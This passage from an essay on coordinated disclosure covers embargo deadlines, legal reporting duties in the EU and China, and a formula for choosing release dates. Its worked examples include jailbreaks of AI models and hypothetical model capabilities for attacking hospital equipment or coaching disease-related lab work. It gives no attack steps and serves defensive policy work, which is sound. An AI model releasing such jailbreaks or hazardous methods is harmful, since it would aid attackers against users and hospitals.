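| Attackers are using the flaw | Tell everyone in the embargo at once and shorten the deadline to about a week | A warning, signs of attack and any workaround |
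| Someone else publishes it | Check how much they have revealed | At least the workaround, and details that are already public |
| A fix appears in public code | Assume skilled attackers can read it | A notice telling users to update |
| The developer doesn't reply | Try other contacts, then a coordinator | Nothing dangerous before the deadline |
| The developer asks for publication | Ask any other affected developers | Everything, if they agree |

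Project Zero's 2026 policy names three of these as exceptions to its fixed deadline. If attackers are using the flaw, Google's separate seven-day rule applies. If others have already published the details, Project Zero may choose to publish too. If the vendor asks for publication, Silvanovich says the team will publish. That last rule is simple when a flaw affects one vendor, but one company's request shouldn't be enough to publish a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

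A developer's silence is a good reason to refuse an extension but a weak reason to publish early, because it may mean either that the developer won't act or that the report went to the wrong address. A clear statement that the developer won't fix the problem is a stronger reason, and Project Zero publishes at once when it gets one. If the finding is a jailbreak that gives help with weapons, the finder should still withhold the prompts, because the developer's refusal doesn't make them any safer to release.

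Extensions should be much rarer than early releases. Google Project Zero's list of exceptions had ten entries out of 2,103 issues in July 2025, and they fall into five groups, which matches its later count of five exceptions in twelve years:

| Case | Normal deadline | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw the team called "task_t considered harmful", 2016 | 90 days | 145 days |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | 90 days | 216 days |
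| A Windows flaw that attackers were using, 2020 | 7 days | 23 days |
| Three flaws that attackers were using, found in October 2020 | 7 days | 98–101 days |
| Samsung's Exynos phone modems, 2023 | 90 days | 136–174 days |

Two of the five cases involved flaws that attackers were already using, so even active exploitation has not always led Project Zero to publish quickly. Silvanovich says the team will keep making rare exceptions, particularly for hardware. She also advises vendors to plan for sudden disclosure, including how to protect users without a patch. An embargo group can prepare in the same way by writing the workaround and public warning on the first day.

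### When the law requires a report

A private agreement can't excuse a company from a legal duty to report. The two most important duties for an embargo come from the EU and China, and they apply at very different points.

Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must send these to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. Independent finders have no such duty but may report voluntarily.

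The embargo can continue after a report to the authorities, because the report is not public, but more people will then know about the flaw. The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It may delay this on security grounds, for example while coordinated disclosure is under way. The added risk from this sharing seems acceptable because the duty to report begins only once attackers already know about the flaw.

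China's rules, in force since September 2021, require a company that provides software or hardware in China to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry therefore receives details of unpatched flaws, when secrecy matters most. A foreign finder can't check who else in the Chinese state sees those details. She should assume that a report to a vendor covered by the rules may reach the government within two days.

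The rules also generally bar finders from publishing before the vendor has a fix, unless the vendor agrees and the authorities have been told. This leaves little room for a disclosure deadline like Project Zero's. Finders may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor, so a researcher in China could report a flaw to an American software company but probably couldn't bring in CERT/CC.

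Neither law fits AI models neatly. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software in them, including any remote processing they need to work. That probably includes the hosted model behind a phone app but may exclude a chatbot used only through a website. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A flaw that lets someone steal a user's data through a model would fit that definition much better than one that lets someone get the model to explain a dangerous procedure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but an incident means harm that has occurred, so a jailbreak found in testing wouldn't count.

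The Chinese rules apply to "network products" and don't mention AI models. They probably cover a flaw in the software that runs a model, but it's doubtful that they cover a jailbreak. A finder whose jailbreak affects a Chinese company's model should plan as if the 48-hour rule applied, and send only what the company needs to reproduce the problem.

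## Setting a release delay: a procedure and worked calculations

An embargo needs an end date, and choosing one means comparing how much publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why experts disagree so sharply about this. Computer security people like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military tradition holds that loose lips sink ships. Swire's answer is that they have different situations in mind:

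| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

A finding can move around this table, and a release date is a guess at when it will have moved far enough. An unpatched software flaw starts in the military cell, because attackers could use the details and users can do little with them. Once a fix exists, users can act on the news, so the flaw moves to the right. If attackers work out the details themselves, the flaw moves up.

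*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and badly where attackers can easily try again and share what they learn, as they can with mass-market software. A public chat model is also easy to attack repeatedly, so its weaknesses are unlikely to stay hidden for long.

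Swire also thought publication helps defenders most when there are many of them and they can't be told without also telling attackers. That describes Linux users well, but not the few makers of DNA-screening programs.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical", since it rates each factor only as high or low. The model can help a finder decide whether to publish, but not on which day.

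### The economics of timing

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats timing as a problem for a public body such as CERT/CC. The body sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor then decides how fast to produce a patch and how good to make it. The best period is long enough for the vendor to finish the patch and short enough to make the vendor hurry.

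Later models add more players. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes users who weigh the protection an update offers against the trouble of installing it, and a hacker who must spend resources to search for flaws. In its model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the hacker few resources. When searching takes many, publication reveals a flaw the hacker might never have found. AI models reduce the resources needed to search, so this result favours shorter delays.

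In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions under which coordinated disclosure works: attackers don't yet know the flaw, vendors patch it faster than others rediscover it, and users can update before attackers turn the patch into an attack. They think AI is weakening all three.

### A simple formula for the date

The formula below is only an illustration and is not taken from any of these models. It leaves out the vendor's reaction, which is central to Arora, Telang and Xu's work, to show what rediscovery alone can justify.

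Let *s* be the half-life of secrecy. If attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any day, the chance that they have it after *t* days is

p(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/s)

Let *h* be the daily harm when attackers have the flaw and defenders know nothing about it. While the flaw is secret, the expected daily harm is h·p(t), which rises over time. Once the flaw is public, assume that attackers certainly have it but that defenders prevent a share *w* of the harm, which leaves h·(1 − w) a day. The finder should publish when secrecy becomes as costly as publicity, which happens when p(t) = 1 − w. Solving for the date *T* gives

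T = s·log2(1/w)

If publication lets defenders prevent a quarter of the harm, the delay T is twice the half-life s. A half-life of 45 days then gives a 90-day delay, and one of 15 days gives a 30-day delay. On these assumptions, Project Zero's move from 90 days to 30 would fit a half-life that falls by two-thirds by January 2028, although Silvanovich gives no such estimate.

The result depends heavily on both inputs:

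| Share of harm prevented (*w*) | *s* = 15 days | *s* = 45 days | *s* = 5.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 45 days | 135 days | 15 years |
| 1/4 | 30 days | 90 days | 10 years |
| 1/2 | 15 days | 45 days | 5.1 years |
| 3/4 | 6 days | 19 days | 2.1 years |
| 9/10 | 2 days | 7 days | 9 months |

The last column uses the half-life implied by Herr and colleagues' revised 2017 rate. With a half-life that long, a 90-day delay makes sense only if publication lets defenders prevent about 97% of the harm, which is hardly plausible for a flaw with no fix. Rediscovery was faster in the first few months than a constant rate implies, but using Chrome's three-month figure only lowers the requirement to about 90%. Rediscovery alone therefore never justified the 90-day rule, and the pressure the rule put on vendors was a better justification.

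### What a fix changes

A released fix raises both *p* and *w*, and both increases favour publishing sooner. Attackers can study the patch, so they are more likely to know about the flaw, and users who hear about the flaw now have an update to install.

Suppose the half-life is 45 days and the vendor releases a patch on day 20. Just before the release, the chance that attackers have the flaw is 27%. If *w* is a quarter, the finder should wait until that chance reaches 75%. Now suppose the patch raises the chance to 80% within a few days and raises *w* to a half. The threshold falls to 50%, and the chance is now above it, so the finder should publish.

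If Silvanovich's working assumption that attackers can use a patch immediately is right, *p* immediately rises to 1 and any benefit to defenders justifies publication. Yet under Full 90, Project Zero would wait another 70 days to publish that flaw. The delay may do little harm, since the vendor's own announcement already tells users to update, but it is hard to defend as a security measure if the assumption is right.

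### What the formula leaves out

Publication can attract new attackers as well as inform those who were already looking. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did, especially when many other flaws were coming out. If new attackers raise the harm after publication by a fifth, the 90-day delay in the example becomes about 150 days. If they raise it by a third or more, the formula gives no publication date.

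An answer of "never" is a sign that something important is missing, and the biggest omission is the effect of deadlines on vendors. Suppose a vendor with a 90-day deadline fixes a flaw on day 80. A finder is considering a 30-day deadline instead. The table gives the expected harm until the fix, measured in days of full harm, with *w* still at a quarter:

| Outcome | *s* = 45 days | *s* = 15 days |
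|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline, fixed on day 80 | 34 | 59 |
| 30-day deadline, fixed on day 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 30-day deadline, still fixed on day 80 | 43 | 51 |

In the last row, the flaw is secret for 30 days and then public without a fix for 50 days. Each of those 50 days counts as three-quarters of a day of full harm. If the half-life is 45 days, the shorter deadline is worthwhile only if it gets the vendor to finish by day 30 at least a quarter of the time. If the half-life is 15 days, the shorter deadline does less harm than the longer one even if the vendor doesn't speed up.

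In *SoK*, a review of AI-assisted flaw-finding, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This suggests that vendors use most of the time they are given, although many fixes may really need about 100 days. Chrome fixed reports that named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days, so a 30-day limit is achievable for at least one large vendor. However, a rushed fix may be a bad one. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely.

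Publication also has scientific value, and if that value is a tenth of *h* per day, the 90-day delay in the example falls to 68 days. A single *p* can't represent both an intelligence agency that already knows about the flaw and a teenager who would never find it.

Nobody knows *s* or *w* well. In October 2026 three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. If that case were typical, the half-life would be about 15 days, but it probably isn't, since people noticed it because the reports collided. Bagnall's rough figure for Samba would imply a half-life of anywhere from seven weeks to five months. If *w* could also be anywhere from an eighth to a half, the formula gives delays between seven weeks and 15 months.

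Records of real attacks don't yet show a sharp fall in the half-life. If attackers were finding secret flaws much sooner, a growing share of attacks should begin before the flaws become public. Lbath and colleagues found no trend from 2022 to 2026. In each of those years, 24% to 30% of the entries they counted in CISA's list of exploited flaws had been listed on or before the day the flaw's public record appeared. But the 2026 data covers only records published up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and attackers may be using flaws that nobody else has noticed.

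Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. That is close to the quarter used above for *w*, but it counts all repairs, including those that owners didn't make because someone published the details.

The formula is more useful for questioning a proposed date than for choosing one. A finder who wants a 30-day deadline when there is no fix can ask whether she believes attackers have an even chance of finding the flaw within about two weeks. If she doesn't, she needs another reason for the deadline, such as a vendor that won't act without one.

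### A date for a capability finding

In a hypothetical example, a closed model comes out on 1 January 2027. On 1 March, a tester finds that the model, with some extra software, can break into a type of network equipment that many hospitals use. The manufacturer and a group of hospital security teams say they need three months to add protections and replace the oldest devices.

If the open-weight lag is four to seven months, a downloadable model with the same ability will arrive between 1 May and 1 August, so secrecy is useful for two to five more months. The formula for software flaws fits this case badly, because many attackers would get the ability at once when someone releases that model.

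The tester should tell the manufacturer and the hospitals immediately and publish the main result on 1 June. Publishing on 1 May would ensure that the result came out before any open-weight model arrived, but the defenders would have only two thirds of the time they need. If the open-weight model is equally likely to arrive on any day in the three-month range, it has about a one in three chance of arriving before 1 June. That risk seems acceptable to let the defenders finish the protections.

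Waiting until 1 August would keep the secret for as long as it could be useful, but the hospitals in the group should be ready by June. The extra two months would mainly harm hospitals outside the group, which still wouldn't know they had a problem. If the tester publishes in June and the open-weight model arrives later, those hospitals get some warning. Until then, attackers would have to use the closed model, whose developer can watch for them.

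The extra software needs a separate release date because it might also improve the open-weight model. The tester should withhold it on 1 June and test it on the new model when that arrives.

If the hospitals miss their target, one extension to 1 July is reasonable, provided they can show what they have finished and what remains. A longer extension would be hard to justify, because by then there is about a two in three chance that an open-weight model will have caught up. If the hospitals had needed six months from the start, secrecy could not have covered the whole period, and the tester should have published safe advice early, such as which equipment to disconnect from the internet.

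Telling defenders first matters more than keeping a finding secret. In the game that Landolt and colleagues analysed, defenders benefited only when they had a stronger model and attackers did not. Giving the model to both sides left defenders about as badly off as before, because attackers have fewer steps to complete, and withholding it from everyone gave defenders no advantage. AISI similarly describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Many hospitals lack that access, so someone who has it may have to do the testing for them.

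Landolt and colleagues also calculated that the best period of exclusive access for Mythos Preview was 168 days. That precision is misleading, because the answer falls to 84 days if the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two. The estimates of each side's abilities came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose a penalty for delay from the range in which neither immediate release nor permanent secrecy would be the best choice. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after about 143 days, so Anthropic could not have given defenders 168 days alone with that level of ability.

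There is better evidence that some defenders used the time they got. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the large US firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

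However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of that fall may come from a similar number of attacks being spread over many more disclosures. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't bring extra attacks, but only weak evidence that the head start prevented any. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes, and the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

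### When to use conditions instead of a date

Suppose a tester finds that a closed model can coach beginners through laboratory work that would help them spread a disease. The hazard may be as high or higher in three months, so a fixed publication date would only be a guess about when the danger will pass.

The tester can link release to conditions instead. She might publish the method once suppliers of the necessary materials have added a check that catches the misuse, or once independent trials show that the coaching gives beginners no real help. An outsider should be able to verify each condition. "When it is safe" doesn't qualify, because anyone who opposes publication can say that it isn't safe yet.

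The conditions for publication may never be met, so the agreement also needs regular reviews, perhaps every six months. Missing a review should have consequences. The agreement could require reviewers who miss one to announce this publicly and pass the decision to another named body. A missed review should not lead to automatic publication, as a missed deadline does in software disclosure, because the hazard may be large and nobody can take the information back.

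Biology has had few formal options of this kind. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 US directive left fundamental research either open or classified. Journals almost always published papers in full, even when the contents might help someone make a virus more dangerous. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a middle course for AI tools, in which the level of risk determines who gets access. Combined with reviews, this lets vaccine researchers use a dangerous method while it remains closed to the public.

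Withholding information can also backfire. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they believed existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise, and a journal let them publish without the genetic sequence. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* treats this as a sincere attempt to be responsible that may have increased the risk. Withholding the sequence also made it harder to study for people working on tests and treatments, so the decision needed a plan for giving them access. In *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, Dover, Barash and colleagues (2021) later published the complete genome of the strain that produces the toxin.

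Dates are harder to manipulate than conditions, so a finder should use a date whenever the hazard is likely to decrease within a few months. In the disease example, she could still set a date for a short public statement that the problem exists, if that wouldn't help attackers much, and use conditions only for releasing the method.

### A procedure and a template

1. Divide the finding into parts and decide which ones would help attackers.
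2. Name the defenders who could reduce the harm, and ask each what they would do and how long it would take.
3. Estimate when attackers will get the dangerous parts anyway, as a range and with the evidence for it.
4. If that range ends within months, choose a date near the point when defenders expect to finish. If the hazard may not fall, write conditions and set a review date.
5. Ask what would have to be true for a date half as long, or twice as long, to be better.
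6. Agree on who can extend the delay and what evidence they must provide.
7. Check halfway through whether defenders are doing the work.

The finder can then record the result on one page. The entries below are for the two invented cases:

| | Hospital equipment | Laboratory coaching |
|---|---|---|
| What is withheld | The result, and separately the extra software | The method and transcripts |
| Reason | Defenders need three months | No defence exists yet |
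| End date or condition | 1 June for the result; the software after testing on an open-weight model | Suppliers' check in place, or trials show no real help |
| Early release | Attacks, a leak, or an open-weight model with the same ability | The method becomes public elsewhere |
| Who may extend | An outside coordinator, once, by 30 days | The review panel, for six months at a time, with written reasons |
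| Who reviews | The coordinator, on 15 April | Biosecurity experts with no stake in the model |

In the laboratory case, if criminals publish part of the method, the panel could warn people without confirming which part works.

### How delays go wrong

A delay can continue because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. The usual sign is a renewal that repeats the reasons for the last one. In the 90-day example, the chance that attackers have the flaw is 75% when the period ends and 94% if the finder waits another 90 days, so each extension needs a stronger case than the one before. That case needs new evidence, such as a failed test of the patch or the discovery of another affected supplier, rather than the vendor's need for more time, which was already true on the first day.

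The person deciding may also benefit from keeping the finding secret. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes an organisation's security motive from its competitive one, and the two can conflict. An AI company might have sound security reasons to withhold a jailbreak and also a commercial reason, such as a product launch next week. In his 2001 draft, Swire expected government agencies and companies with monopoly power to keep more secret than was good for society. The developer should therefore provide evidence about a delay but should not be able to extend it alone. Finders have interests too. A security company, for example, can win customers by publishing first, which is a reason to have an outsider check that the date is neither too early nor too late.

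Sometimes no defender uses the time. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws to outside maintainers. Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that selected their reports carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those reported by programmes that sent reports in bulk. The programmes also differ in the software they cover and the quality of their reports, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a finder who has sent hundreds of reports to a small project shouldn't assume that anyone is working on them.

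Halfway through the delay, the researcher can ask who is working on the fix and what they have finished. If nobody has started, she can offer a patch, find someone to help or publish a workaround. If work still doesn't start, she should move the release date earlier, because the delay is giving attackers time to find the flaw without bringing users any closer to a fix.
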